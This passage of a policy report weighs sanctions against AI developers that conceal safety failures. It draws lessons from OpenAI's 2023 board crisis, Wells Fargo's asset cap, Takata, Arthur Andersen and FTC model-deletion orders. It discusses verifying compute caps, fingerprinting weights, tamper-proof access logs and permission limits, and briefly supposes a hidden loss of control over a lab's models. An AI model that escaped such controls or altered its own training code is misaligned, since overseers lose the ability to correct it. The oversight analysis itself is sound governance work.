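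Many employees also held equity in the for-profit business, which would lose value if investors or senior researchers followed Altman out. The independent directors had no such stake, which freed them from commercial pressure but meant that other people would bear the financial loss from their decision. It is hard to tell how much the money mattered to employees compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence.

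Microsoft's offer of jobs made the employees' threat to resign believable. Those who signed the letter did not risk losing their income, because they had jobs waiting at Microsoft, and OpenAI could not easily replace them, because hundreds of colleagues had signed too. California law, which voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, also made it easier to move. Once most of the staff seemed ready to leave, even employees who distrusted Altman had reason to sign, because those who stayed might be left with nearly worthless shares in an empty company.

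The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of whether the staff thought Altman was honest. Sutskever signed even though he had written the memo accusing Altman of lying. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

Dismissing Altman would probably have failed to incapacitate him as a leader even if the directors had refused to reinstate him. He could have resumed work at Microsoft with much of the same team, outside the nonprofit's control. They would not have had to start from nothing, since Microsoft already held rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. The board would have kept a company with few people to run it.

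The failed removal also changed who oversaw Altman. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline and stricter rules on conflicts of interest. A hotline can make concealed safety failures more likely to be detected if staff trust it. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after the company dissolved her team in 2024.

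### Disqualification by a regulator or court

A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him. A regulator or court needs more proof to bar someone from a whole class of jobs, and the bar still applies if that person changes employers. The table compares OpenAI's board with three existing legal routes, none of them written for AI.

| Route | Who decides | What they must find | Where the person may not work |
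|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | A majority of directors | No specific wrongdoing | OpenAI |
| US securities law | A federal court, at the SEC's request | Securities fraud, and conduct showing unfitness to serve | As an officer or director of a company that files reports with the SEC |
| US banking law | A banking regulator, after a hearing if the person contests it | Misconduct that harmed the bank or its depositors or enriched the person, plus dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety | Any insured bank, unless regulators consent |
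| UK company law | A court, after an official investigation | Conduct that makes the person unfit to manage a company | As a director or manager of any company, for up to 15 years, unless a court consents |

The legal routes generally use the civil standard of proof, which requires showing that the accusation is more likely true than not. This is easier to meet than the criminal standard, but McCauley's statement that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" would not meet it. The SEC would need to prove a deception connected with securities, so lying to a director about a safety review would not be enough unless investors were deceived too.

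A securities bar also does not cover every company. OpenAI was privately held in 2023, so a bar would not have kept Altman from running it. The bar could have kept him out of Microsoft's top management, though perhaps not from leading a research group there. De Vynck reported in *All of Musk’s claims in lawsuit against OpenAI rejected in federal trial* that OpenAI expected to sell shares to the public in late 2026 or early 2027, which would allow a bar to cover its executives. Personal liability is a different sanction, and the states seeking it against Altman in 2026 could win damages or penalties without removing him from his job.

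The banking model seems to suit frontier developers best, because it is tied to the safety of the institution and covers the whole industry. It also lets regulators suspend someone during a pending case if the bank or its depositors need protection. An AI regulator with a similar power could keep a chief executive away from staff and records during an inquiry, and give him a prompt hearing. It could question the lawyers who had supposedly cleared a model to skip review, although the company might claim legal privilege over their advice. Staff could still resign in protest, but they could not bring the leader back by signing a letter, and a competitor covered by the same law could not put him in charge of the team.

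## Wells Fargo: seven years under a cap on growth

Employees of Wells Fargo, then the third-largest US bank, opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and senior managers misreported the practice to the board and regulators. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it had repaired its controls. The cap lasted more than seven years and is probably the best-documented growth restriction on any large company. The misconduct was financial and put nobody in physical danger, but the same kind of sanction could also suit an AI developer.

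### Fake accounts and a small first fine

Wells Fargo pressed branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible. Between 2002 and 2016, employees forged signatures, moved customers' money into unauthorised accounts, and changed contact details so that customers would not find out. The bank admitted this in 2020, according to the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. Top managers of the retail division had known since 2002. They told the board that individual employees were to blame, not the sales targets.

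Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. A 2015 memorandum to regulators had left out the number of employees who had lost their jobs over sales misconduct, which would have shown how far the problem had spread.

*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Financial Services Committee, found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had known about dangerous sales practices at the bank since 2009. The Federal Reserve wrote private letters about the bank's weak risk management from 2013 onwards, but they had little effect.

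The first large public penalty came in September 2016, when two federal regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney fined the bank $185 million, according to The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth*. This was less than four days' profit at the rate Wells Fargo reported for early 2018. The bank dropped its sales targets, but further abuses surfaced in its car-loan and mortgage businesses, and it repeatedly sent regulators deficient repair plans. Until 2017 it also had a policy that let it misuse legal privilege to hide documents from regulators and its own board.

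### What the order required

The cap limited the bank's total assets to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities. Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans, but once it reached the limit, it had to shrink one business to expand another.

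The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) applied the limit to the bank's average assets over the current and previous quarters. If assets averaged $1.93 trillion in one quarter, they could average $1.97 trillion in the next. The bank could not stay under the limit just by selling assets on the last day of a quarter, because its reporting form used an average for the whole quarter.

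The bank had to submit two plans within 60 days, one for better oversight by its board and one for managing compliance and operational risks. Outside experts acceptable to the Federal Reserve would review the improvements, and a second outside review would check whether they lasted. The cap would end once the Federal Reserve had accepted the plans, the bank had put them into effect and the first review was satisfactory. The rest of the order would remain in force after the bank began to grow again.

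Every director had to sign the order. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year, although Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* (2018) pointed out that the order did not require this.

### Why it took seven years

Chief executive Timothy Sloan said on the day of the order that the bank might satisfy the Federal Reserve by the end of September 2018. According to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*, he later moved the date to 2019 and then beyond 2019. In March 2019 he told Congress that the bank was in compliance with its repair plans. The OCC publicly contradicted him the same day, and he announced his departure that month. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded that the bank was then no closer to complying with its orders than in 2016. The Democratic staff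 thought key leaders had focused on getting the cap lifted instead of fixing the weaknesses that led to it.

Charles Scharf, an outsider, took over in October 2019 and found much more to repair. Levitt, in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment*, describes a manager who looked into a complaint about an account balance and found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system to ensure that staff processed such deposits quickly. It had to check thousands of procedures for similar gaps, and an internal panel scored each repair from 1 to 100 and sent weak ones back. By late 2024 the bank was spending $2.5 billion more a year on risk and control than in 2018, according to The Daily Upside.

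Nobody can say how much of this was due to Scharf and how much to the cap, but the cap gave the board a reason to keep funding the work. An earlier restriction had worked much faster, but it required the bank to rewrite a document, which is a far smaller job than changing how more than 200,000 employees work. In 2016 regulators barred Wells Fargo from certain acquisitions because its plan for winding itself down in a crisis was inadequate, and the bank produced an acceptable plan within months.

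The Federal Reserve relaxed the cap once, in April 2020, when the government was offering emergency loans to small businesses through banks. Its *Amendment of Consent Order* let Wells Fargo exclude these loans from the capped total if it gave the fees to the Treasury or an approved charity. This was a sensible way to help customers without rewarding the bank. But when the programme's first $349 billion ran out days later, Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of it.

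The cap ended on 30 May 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2025) announced this on 3 June. The rest of the order ended in March 2026, after the second outside review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

### A cost that grows until the repair is done

Neither side foresaw how expensive the cap would become. Schroeder and LaCapra (2018), in *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, reported the bank's forecast for the first year. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020), a Refinitiv commentary (2023) and Levitt's article gave later estimates.

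| Date | Estimated cost | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $300M to $400M of profit in 2018 | The bank's own forecast | Schroeder and LaCapra |
| August 2020 | About $4B of profit so far | Growth at the industry average | InvestmentNews |
| January 2023 | $650B of assets, or roughly $6.5B of profit a year at a 1% return | Growth in line with the six largest banks | Refinitiv |
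| February 2025 | More than $36B of profit so far | Growth in line with major rivals | Levitt |

The bank's main fines and settlements over fake accounts and other consumer abuses between 2016 and 2022 came to about $8.1 billion, some of which went to customers and investors. The last estimate is more than four times as large, but it is probably too high, because a bank in a scandal might have grown more slowly than its rivals anyway. More than five years into the cap, Scharf said it was not a material limitation at the time because demand for loans was weak (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*). Even if the true cost was half the estimate, it was more than twice the fines and settlements.

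Spread over seven years, $36 billion is about $430 million a month. At that rate, spending an extra $1 billion to finish repairs three months earlier would save the bank almost $1.3 billion. A fine creates no such incentive, because the company owes the same amount however quickly it repairs the fault. The Federal Reserve also did not have to work out in advance how large a penalty would change the bank's behaviour, because the cost kept rising until the bank acted.

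A drawback of the growth cap is that its final cost depends on how fast rivals grow and how long the repair takes, and only loosely on how serious the misconduct was.

The cap has probably deterred other banks more than a fine would have. In October 2024 an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether her bank was under a secret asset cap. She answered vaguely, and Citigroup's shares fell 5% before she clarified that it was not. The threat is credible because regulators have since capped another bank. That same month the OCC capped the assets of TD Bank's US retail business at $434 billion over money laundering, as Muccigrosso reported in *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (2025).

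### Bans on individual executives

The fines and the cap fell mainly on shareholders, so the OCC also pursued the people responsible. In January 2020 John Stumpf, Sloan's predecessor as chief executive, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. In its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, the OCC sought another $37.5 million from five executives, $25 million of it from Tolstedt. She settled in 2023 for $17 million and a ban, and a court sentenced her to three years' probation for the obstruction.

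The case of Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail division's risk officer, is the closest to concealment in an AI company. An administrative judge found that she broke federal law by trying to keep important information from senior leaders, the board and regulators, according to OFIA (2022), the office that hears such cases. A risk officer, like the head of safety testing at an AI developer, largely decides what everyone else learns about a danger.

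But the process was slow. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) with Russ Anderson came almost six years after the charges. Bans also apply only within the industry. Sloan, who was not among those charged, went to work for a private equity firm, which a ban from insured banks would not have prevented. Similarly, someone banned only from frontier developers could still run a smaller AI company.

### Customers, rivals and the regulator's discretion

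To stay under the limit, Wells Fargo turned away business. It pushed out $15 billion of deposits from financial institutions in the first months, according to *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, told Muccigrosso that the bank lost 2.2% of all US bank deposits because of the cap, and that many of these went to regional banks. Large corporate deposits are mostly uninsured and tend to be withdrawn quickly in a panic, so the cap may have moved some risk to smaller banks.

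Wells Fargo's large US rivals increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. This is acceptable if the rivals behave better, but capping an AI developer's growth could backfire, because customers might move to a company with weaker safeguards that nobody has yet investigated.

David Zaring, a law professor at the Wharton School, objected that good risk management is a matter of judgement, so a regulator could use the same reasoning to cap any bank's growth at any time. Wells Fargo's progress was also confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether the Federal Reserve was being careful or just slow. The Federal Reserve had little reason to hurry, since leaving the cap in place had almost no downside for it.

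The cap also did not stop Wells Fargo from pursuing profit. In December 2022 the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complained that new products and growth initiatives had delayed the bank's reforms. A limit on total size leaves a company free to expand its most profitable activities and drop others.

### Capping an AI developer's training compute

The nearest equivalent to a bank's assets is training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train its models. An inspector can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the time they run. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second will perform about 6 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. The cap should cover the company's total over a quarter, because a limit on each model would let the developer split a large training run into stages and count each separately.

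A developer that has hidden a safety failure should not be the only source of these figures. If it rents chips, the cloud provider has billing records, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers keep records and help verify what customers do. If it owns its chips, inspectors could compare its reports with chip purchases and electricity use. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they are working on, and that inspectors rerun parts of the training to check that the process the developer described produces those weights. This would catch a false description of a training run, but only on chips that keep such records and that inspectors know about.

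Improving algorithmic efficiency is the larger problem. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer under a fixed compute cap could do the equivalent of 2.8 times as much training after one year, and about 2,000 times as much after the 88 months that Wells Fargo waited. The bank's cap became tighter over time, because inflation made $1.95 trillion worth less each year. To offset the efficiency gains, a regulator would have to cut an AI developer's compute limit by about 65% a year. The estimate is uncertain (the plausible halving time ranges from five to 14 months), so the regulator should also test what the developer's new models can do.

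### Freezing releases

A limit on releases is easier to check, since customers and competitors notice a new model. The regulator would track which models the developer offers, to whom and with what tools. It could record a digital fingerprint of each approved weight file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An independent monitor could then check the files on the company's servers against these fingerprints for the regulator.

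The fingerprint would not reveal every improvement. An old model can become more capable if the developer lets it work longer on each task or connects it to new software, and cheaper computing makes both more affordable. The freeze should also limit how much computing the model uses per task and what software it can connect to. It should exempt security fixes, perhaps on the terms of the pandemic exception, which would require the developer to give up any extra revenue.

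A release freeze directly limits revenue but does nothing about a dangerous model inside the company. It suits a developer that hid a failure affecting customers. If the developer hid a loss of control in its own lab, the freeze could leave it with more chips for running the model internally.

### Limiting internal use

Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a limit on internal use would slow their research. A regulator could limit the chip-hours spent on internal work, the number of copies running at once, or the permissions each copy has. A cloud provider can see that chips are busy but often cannot tell whether they are serving customers or the developer's researchers. Verifying compliance would therefore depend on access logs, which a monitor should copy to a system the company cannot edit.

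A cap on chip-hours would become looser as models became more efficient, because they could do more work in each hour. Limits on permissions would be less affected. A rule that no model may change training code without a person's approval restricts a fast model as much as a slow one, although the person may start approving changes without reading them. If a developer has hidden a loss of control, limits on permissions seem the best starting point, with a cap on chip-hours as a second check.

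Whichever measure it chose, the regulator would need to set clearer conditions for lifting the cap than it did for Wells Fargo, where the two sides spent months agreeing on what "adopt and implement" meant. It could name the tests the developer must pass, have outsiders run them, and commit to answering each application within, say, 60 days. Wells Fargo could survive seven years without growing because most of its customers stayed. An AI developer restricted to old models for even two years might not survive, and the cap would then have closed it without a plan for its weights.

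## Takata and Arthur Andersen: what remained after the company closed

Takata, a Japanese car parts maker, gave carmakers false test results for airbags that could kill drivers and passengers. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the US, destroyed papers about its client Enron when it expected an investigation. Neither company survived, although no authority ordered either to close. Takata could not pay for the recall of its airbags, while Andersen lost many of its clients and then its right to audit public companies. Competitors took over much of both businesses.

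### Airbags that burst

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant, which burns in a crash and fills the bag with gas. In the late 1990s Takata began developing inflators that used mainly ammonium nitrate as the propellant, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Takata to Pay $1 Billion Plead Guilty*. Years of heat and humidity can damage this propellant so that it burns too fast and bursts the canister, throwing metal fragments at the person behind the airbag. By January 2017 the defect had killed at least 16 people worldwide and injured more than 180, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Takata agrees to plead guilty and pay $1 billion* (2017).

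Takata admitted that it supplied false and manipulated test data from 2000 to 2015, according to the Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. Its executives kept withholding the true results after inflators began rupturing in cars and killing people. DW's *Takata pleads guilty in airbag scandal* (2017) reported that senior executives learned in 2009 that employees had falsified reports but did not discipline those employees until 2015. The carmakers relied on Takata's own tests, much as businesses that build on an AI model rely on the developer's safety results.

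### A billion dollars, mostly for carmakers

In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud, and the next month a federal judge in Michigan sentenced it to pay $1 billion. Carmakers were to receive $850 million for recall and replacement costs, and injured people who had not yet settled with Takata were to share $125 million. The remaining $25 million was a fine. Takata also had to serve three years' probation and accept an independent monitor for the same period.

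The fine was only 2.5% of the total, but a larger one would have done little good. Takata was caught in Coffee's deterrence trap. It already owed more than it could pay, so each extra dollar for the government would have left less for the victims.

Prosecutors charged three former executives, Shinichi Tanaka, Hideo Nakajima and Tsuneo Chikaraishi, with conspiracy and wire fraud, alleging that they hid the defect from carmakers. According to Consumerist's *3 Takata Execs Face Criminal Charges Over Handling Of Deadly Airbag Defect* (2017), the indictment also alleged that Tanaka told a junior engineer by email to "XX" unfavourable test data, the company's term for erasing it. The men lived in Japan, and Gardner Business Media's *U.S. Indicts 3 Former Takata Execs for Conspiracy in Airbag Scandal* described extradition as unlikely. The Justice Department's *United States v. Tanaka et al. (Takata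 Corporation)*, a case page last updated in September 2023, still listed them as indicted and gave no outcome, so the charges were apparently unresolved more than six years after the company's guilty plea.

### The operation that had to stay open

Takata filed for bankruptcy in Japan and the US in June 2017. In April 2018 Key Safety Systems, a Chinese-owned competitor based in Michigan, bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion and renamed itself Joyson Safety Systems. It acquired the plants and staff that made seat belts, steering wheels and other airbag parts. It did not take over the ammonium nitrate inflators or the liabilities that came with them.

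A remnant of Takata kept making replacement inflators because carmakers still had tens of millions of the company's defective ones to replace. If the authorities had shut every Takata factory, drivers would have waited longer with dangerous airbags in their cars.

Victims also had a financial interest in keeping the rest of the business running. The carmakers' $850 million came out of the sale price, and a buyer would have paid far less for idle factories than for working ones. Closing the company completely would have prevented any repeat of the fraud, but it would have left less money to compensate the people already harmed.

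Even with the sale, the money fell well short, and carmakers had to bear most of the many billions of dollars the recalls cost them. Injured people could claim on the $125 million fund and on a trust created in the bankruptcy. But both had limited money, and unrepaired cars went on injuring people after Takata had gone. Someone hurt years later depended on money the administrators had held back, or on a claim against the carmaker.

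### Seventeen days of shredding

Andersen audited Enron's accounts and also sold it consulting services. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), published by Justia, describes how the firm came to destroy its Enron papers. In August 2001 a senior Enron accountant warned David Duncan, who led Andersen's Enron team, of looming problems. On 9 October an Andersen lawyer noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". The next day a partner urged staff at a training meeting to follow the firm's document policy. He said that if they destroyed material under the normal policy and someone sued the next day, that would be great, because the material would be "gone and irretrievable".

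On 23 October, four days after Andersen learned that the SEC had asked Enron for information, Duncan told his team to comply with the policy. Staff then destroyed large amounts of paper and electronic files. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed Andersen.

Andersen blamed a few employees in Houston, but Brickey (2003) points out in *Andersen's Fall from Grace* that partners in Chicago and London had also deleted files and shredded records. The firm reported the destruction to the SEC and the Justice Department on 4 January 2002, eight weeks after the destruction had stopped. That was too late to save the records, whereas an early report of a safety failure lets others act on it.

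Milder sanctions had already failed with Andersen. In 1996 it paid $10.3 million and received a deferred prosecution agreement over its work for Colonial Realty, a property company. Andersen had begun destroying its Colonial files as the client got into trouble. In June 2001 it accepted a $7 million fine and a court order not to break securities law again, for approving false accounts at Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company. By then Andersen had promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended in that case, and his new job included limiting the firm's exposure to lawsuits. He wrote the document policy that staff later cited when they shredded the Enron papers.

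Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002 for obstructing justice. The firm asked for another deferred prosecution agreement and offered to accept reforms and a monitor. The talks broke down mainly because the Justice Department wanted the firm itself to admit wrongdoing, while Andersen would admit only that some employees had done wrong. The jury deliberated for seven days, declared itself deadlocked, and convicted Andersen after three more days. Under SEC rules, a firm with a felony conviction could not audit public companies without a waiver. Andersen gave up that work at the end of August.

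### What brought the firm down

Critics blame the prosecution for Andersen's collapse. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* calls it misguided in retrospect and argues that tough civil sanctions on the guilty part of a business harm fewer innocent people. Brickey answers that prosecutors could not have charged the Houston office alone because it was not a separate legal entity. She also thinks Andersen's own failings destroyed it. Some clients began leaving in January, before there was serious talk of an indictment, and Delta Air Lines, FedEx and Merck had left by the time prosecutors unsealed it. Even without an indictment, the firm expected to lose up to a quarter of its US revenue.

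*Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by what is now the Government Accountability Office, cites research that supports her. Some Andersen clients' share prices fell when the firm admitted the shredding, which suggests that investors had begun to doubt its other audits. But while a firm may recover from losing a quarter of its revenue, an audit firm that cannot audit public companies has lost its main business. Andersen was probably in serious trouble before the indictment, and the conviction made recovery almost impossible.

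### A reversal with nothing left to restore

On 31 May 2005, almost three years after the verdict, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if the firm honestly believed its conduct was lawful. At the prosecutors' request, she had also dropped the word "dishonestly" from the usual instruction and allowed a conviction if the firm meant merely to "impede" an inquiry. The Court objected that an innocent person who persuades someone to withhold information also impedes an inquiry. It also faulted the instructions for not requiring a link between the shredding and any particular proceeding that Andersen had in mind.

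The Court's ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent, legal experts told the New York Times. A second trial might have decided that, but prosecutors did not seek one.

A court that overturns a fine can order the money returned, and a company that wins back a permit can start operating again. But Andersen had no audit practice to reopen, because its clients and partners had moved to other firms. Delaying the SEC's disqualification until the appeal was over might have helped a little, but it could not have kept clients at a firm that might soon be unable to sign their accounts.

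Congress dealt with the legal weakness much faster than the courts did. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created new offences for destroying evidence, partly in response to Andersen's defence. The SEC also changed its approach when WorldCom, another Andersen client, disclosed a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. The SEC sued the next day, obtained an order against destroying records, and asked for a court-appointed monitor at the start of the case. These steps protected the evidence without closing the company.

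### The same auditors at other firms

Most of Andersen's 85,000 partners and staff worldwide were not directly responsible for what happened at Enron, according to *BYU Study* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2022). Larry Katzen, a former partner, recalled in *Lyceum* (Gies College of Business, 2015) that partners lost their capital, retirement plans and health insurance. Andersen's US workforce fell from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000 by the end of August 2002.

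About half of Arthur Andersen's US staff moved to other firms under deals those firms made with Andersen, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. About 750 partners and 7,000 other employees joined the four remaining large accounting firms. Others started or joined new consultancies such as Huron. Baylor Business Review reported that most audit and tax partners under 50 moved in groups to one of those four firms, while an estimated 20% of younger employees changed careers.

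Middle-ranking staff seem to have fared worse than these figures suggest. *Long-Run Career Consequences for Andersen's Putative Partners* (Sellers and Fogarty, 2018) followed 267 Andersen managers from seven Midwestern cities and compared them with similar people at another large firm. The former Andersen managers were much less likely to stay in large firms or in public accounting, or to become partners. The BYU study, by contrast, found that former Andersen auditors later outperformed their peers, and its researchers suggest that they had learned from the experience. Both results can be true, because if weaker auditors were more likely to leave the profession, those who remained would look better than average even if they had learned nothing.

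Half of the 34 former Andersen clients that GAO surveyed followed the partner in charge of their audit to that partner's new firm. These clients did not have to explain their business to a new auditor, but the same person continued to judge their accounts. Only 13% of Andersen's public clients chose a firm outside the largest four.

Andersen's collapse made an already concentrated audit market more concentrated. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. Five equal firms score 2,000 and four score 2,500, and US antitrust guidelines at the time treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The four remaining firms were not equal, and in some industries two of them audited more than 70% of all assets. The four together audited 78% of US public companies and 99% of public company sales. Covaleski reported that 88% of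 the large companies GAO surveyed would not consider a firm outside the four.

GAO found no evidence by 2003 that this had harmed competition. Audit fees were rising, but auditors' work was changing too, so the cause was unclear. Research on audit quality was inconclusive, partly because outsiders can rarely tell a good audit from a poor one when no fraud comes to light. At most, the evidence suggests that closing Andersen did no obvious damage to auditing in the first year. It gives no sign that audits improved as a result.

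Andersen's closure also made it harder to threaten another large audit firm with closure, because only four remained. In 2005 prosecutors gave one of them, KPMG, a deferred prosecution agreement over illegal tax shelters. A conviction might have left large companies with three auditors to choose from, and fewer where conflicts of interest ruled one out. A government that closes one of a handful of frontier developers would face the same problem with the others.

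### Was Andersen a special case?

Companies and their lawyers often cite Andersen as proof that a conviction will put a company out of business, but Markoff found no public company that had failed because of a conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the counts from his draft, which covered 51 companies convicted between 2001 and 2010.

| What happened afterwards | Companies |
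|---|---|
| Still in business on the same stock exchange, with no merger or change of name | 36 |
| Merged or sold on favourable terms | 11 |
| Failed for reasons other than the conviction | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |

Despite these counts, the risk could still be above zero. If each conviction had a 5.7% chance of destroying the company, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that all 51 companies survived. A study of publicly traded companies also could not have included Andersen, which was a private partnership.

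Markoff accepts that some companies are more exposed than others, and would keep deferred prosecution agreements for those whose core business a conviction would threaten. Andersen was clearly such a company, because its conviction disqualified it from its main work. Samuel Buell, one of the lawyers who prosecuted Andersen, gives a different reason for its exposure in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*. Audit firms were exceptionally at risk, he writes, because the service they sold depended heavily on their reputation for honesty. Investors rely on an auditor's signature only if the auditor seems honest, so a firm that shreds evidence makes its own audits less valuable to them.

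Most companies sell things that customers can judge for themselves. A plane whose maker has a criminal record can still be safe to fly in if somebody else has checked it. An AI developer's customers can judge only part of what they buy. They can see whether a model writes good code, but they have to trust the developer about dangerous abilities that they cannot test. A developer convicted of concealment would probably lose cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, and keep others because its model still worked.

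Lawmakers can control the legal disqualification more easily than the loss of trust. If an AI law automatically withdrew a developer's permission to operate after any conviction, prosecutors would have to choose between closing the company and not charging it. They might then avoid charging developers whose models many businesses used. If a regulator could decide separately whether to suspend a convicted developer, prosecutors would be free to bring the case.

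### When to close a company

The case for closing Andersen is that it destroyed evidence again after receiving a deferred prosecution agreement, fines and a court order. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* concludes that the firm's "death penalty" was justified. Closure ensured that a firm with a habit of promoting people whom regulators had punished would not audit another public company. It may also have frightened the other four large accounting firms, but that effect is hard to measure because new laws and closer supervision arrived at the same time.

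Closure needs stronger proof than other sanctions because nobody can undo it. Ideally the company could finish its appeals first, but Andersen's took three years, and a dangerous developer could do a lot of harm in that time. Temporary suspension can protect the public while the courts decide. A suspension may still ruin the company, so it should cover no more of the business than the danger requires.

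Authorities also need to secure money for victims before a company stops earning it. Andersen's North American business took in $4.3 billion in its last full year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting*. In August 2002 the umbrella organisation for its foreign offices announced plans to pay nearly $60 million to Enron's creditors, employees and shareholders, a tiny part of what they had lost. The US firm, which had audited Enron, was not part of those settlements and was still defending dozens of other lawsuits with almost no new income.

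When an AI developer closes, someone also has to decide what buyers may take, because the dangerous model may be what they want. With Takata and Andersen, other firms could take the useful parts and leave the worst behind. Key Safety Systems could acquire Takata's seat-belt factories without the dangerous inflators, because the two were separate products with separate equipment. Andersen's rivals hired its auditors without its management, and could train and supervise the auditors in their own way.

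## Deleting models: what would survive the closure of an AI developer

The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has made several companies agree to destroy AI models. These orders come closer to removing a capability than a fine or a closure does, but they concerned a photo app, a children's diet programme and a chain of pharmacies. The sale of a frontier developer's models could not simply exclude their dangerous abilities, as the sale of Takata excluded its airbag inflators, because the same weight files contain the useful abilities. Other organisations may also hold copies of those files.

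### Three orders to destroy models

Everalbum ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that between September 2017 and August 2019 the company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public images to build four datasets, and that some users had never agreed to face recognition. Everalbum settled in 2021 without admitting or denying this. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required it to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information. The words "in part" covered models trained on the combined datasets, even if most of the training images were lawful.

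Deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep what it had learned from them. *Position* (2026), a paper on wrongfully acquired training data, argues that a company in that situation turns its violation into a permanent commercial asset. Commissioner Rohit Chopra noted that the FTC's earlier settlements with Google and Facebook had not made either company give up its technology.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled claims that they had collected health data from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million, according to the Department of Justice. They also had to destroy, within 90 days, any models built even partly on the children's data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

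In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a settlement over using face recognition in its shops in ways the FTC considered unfair. The settlement took effect through the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the images and everything derived from them, and barred it from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid also had to find the outside parties that had received the images or models, tell them to delete their copies and demand written confirmation. The order exempted government bodies from this step. A similar exemption for a frontier developer would leave any copy held by a military or intelligence agency untouched.

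### Checking that a model is gone

All three companies had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. The Everalbum order also let the FTC demand records at ten days' notice and interview employees who agreed to talk. It was to last at least 20 years and bind any company that took over the business.

These powers help only if investigators know where to look. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on how the law can halt AI systems, points out that outsiders cannot readily confirm a deletion, because weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derived model hard to recognise. It adds that an agency that supervises a developer continuously may learn to check, while a court that issues a single order may lack the access or expertise. A sworn statement from a developer that has just misled a regulator is weak evidence, but whoever signs it risks prosecution if it is false. The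 regulator should therefore require signatures from the engineers who control the storage systems as well as from a lawyer.

Everalbum's later history shows a second limit. The company, renamed Paravision, told the FTC in 2022 that it had made the required deletions on time. It also reported that its face recognition ranked among the best in the world, and that it had trained the products it sold on public datasets, images of consenting employees and purchased images. If this is true, Everalbum complied fully and still had a leading product. The order removed the models built on Ever users' faces but not the company's knowledge of how to build others. That was reasonable for a privacy violation, but it would be a poor result if the danger lay in what the models could do.

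### The FTC's retreat

The FTC has since become less willing to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quoted Commissioner Mark Meador calling the deletion of data and algorithms among "the more extreme measures". He said that all options remained available but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The same day, 30 March 2026, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required neither payment nor deletion.

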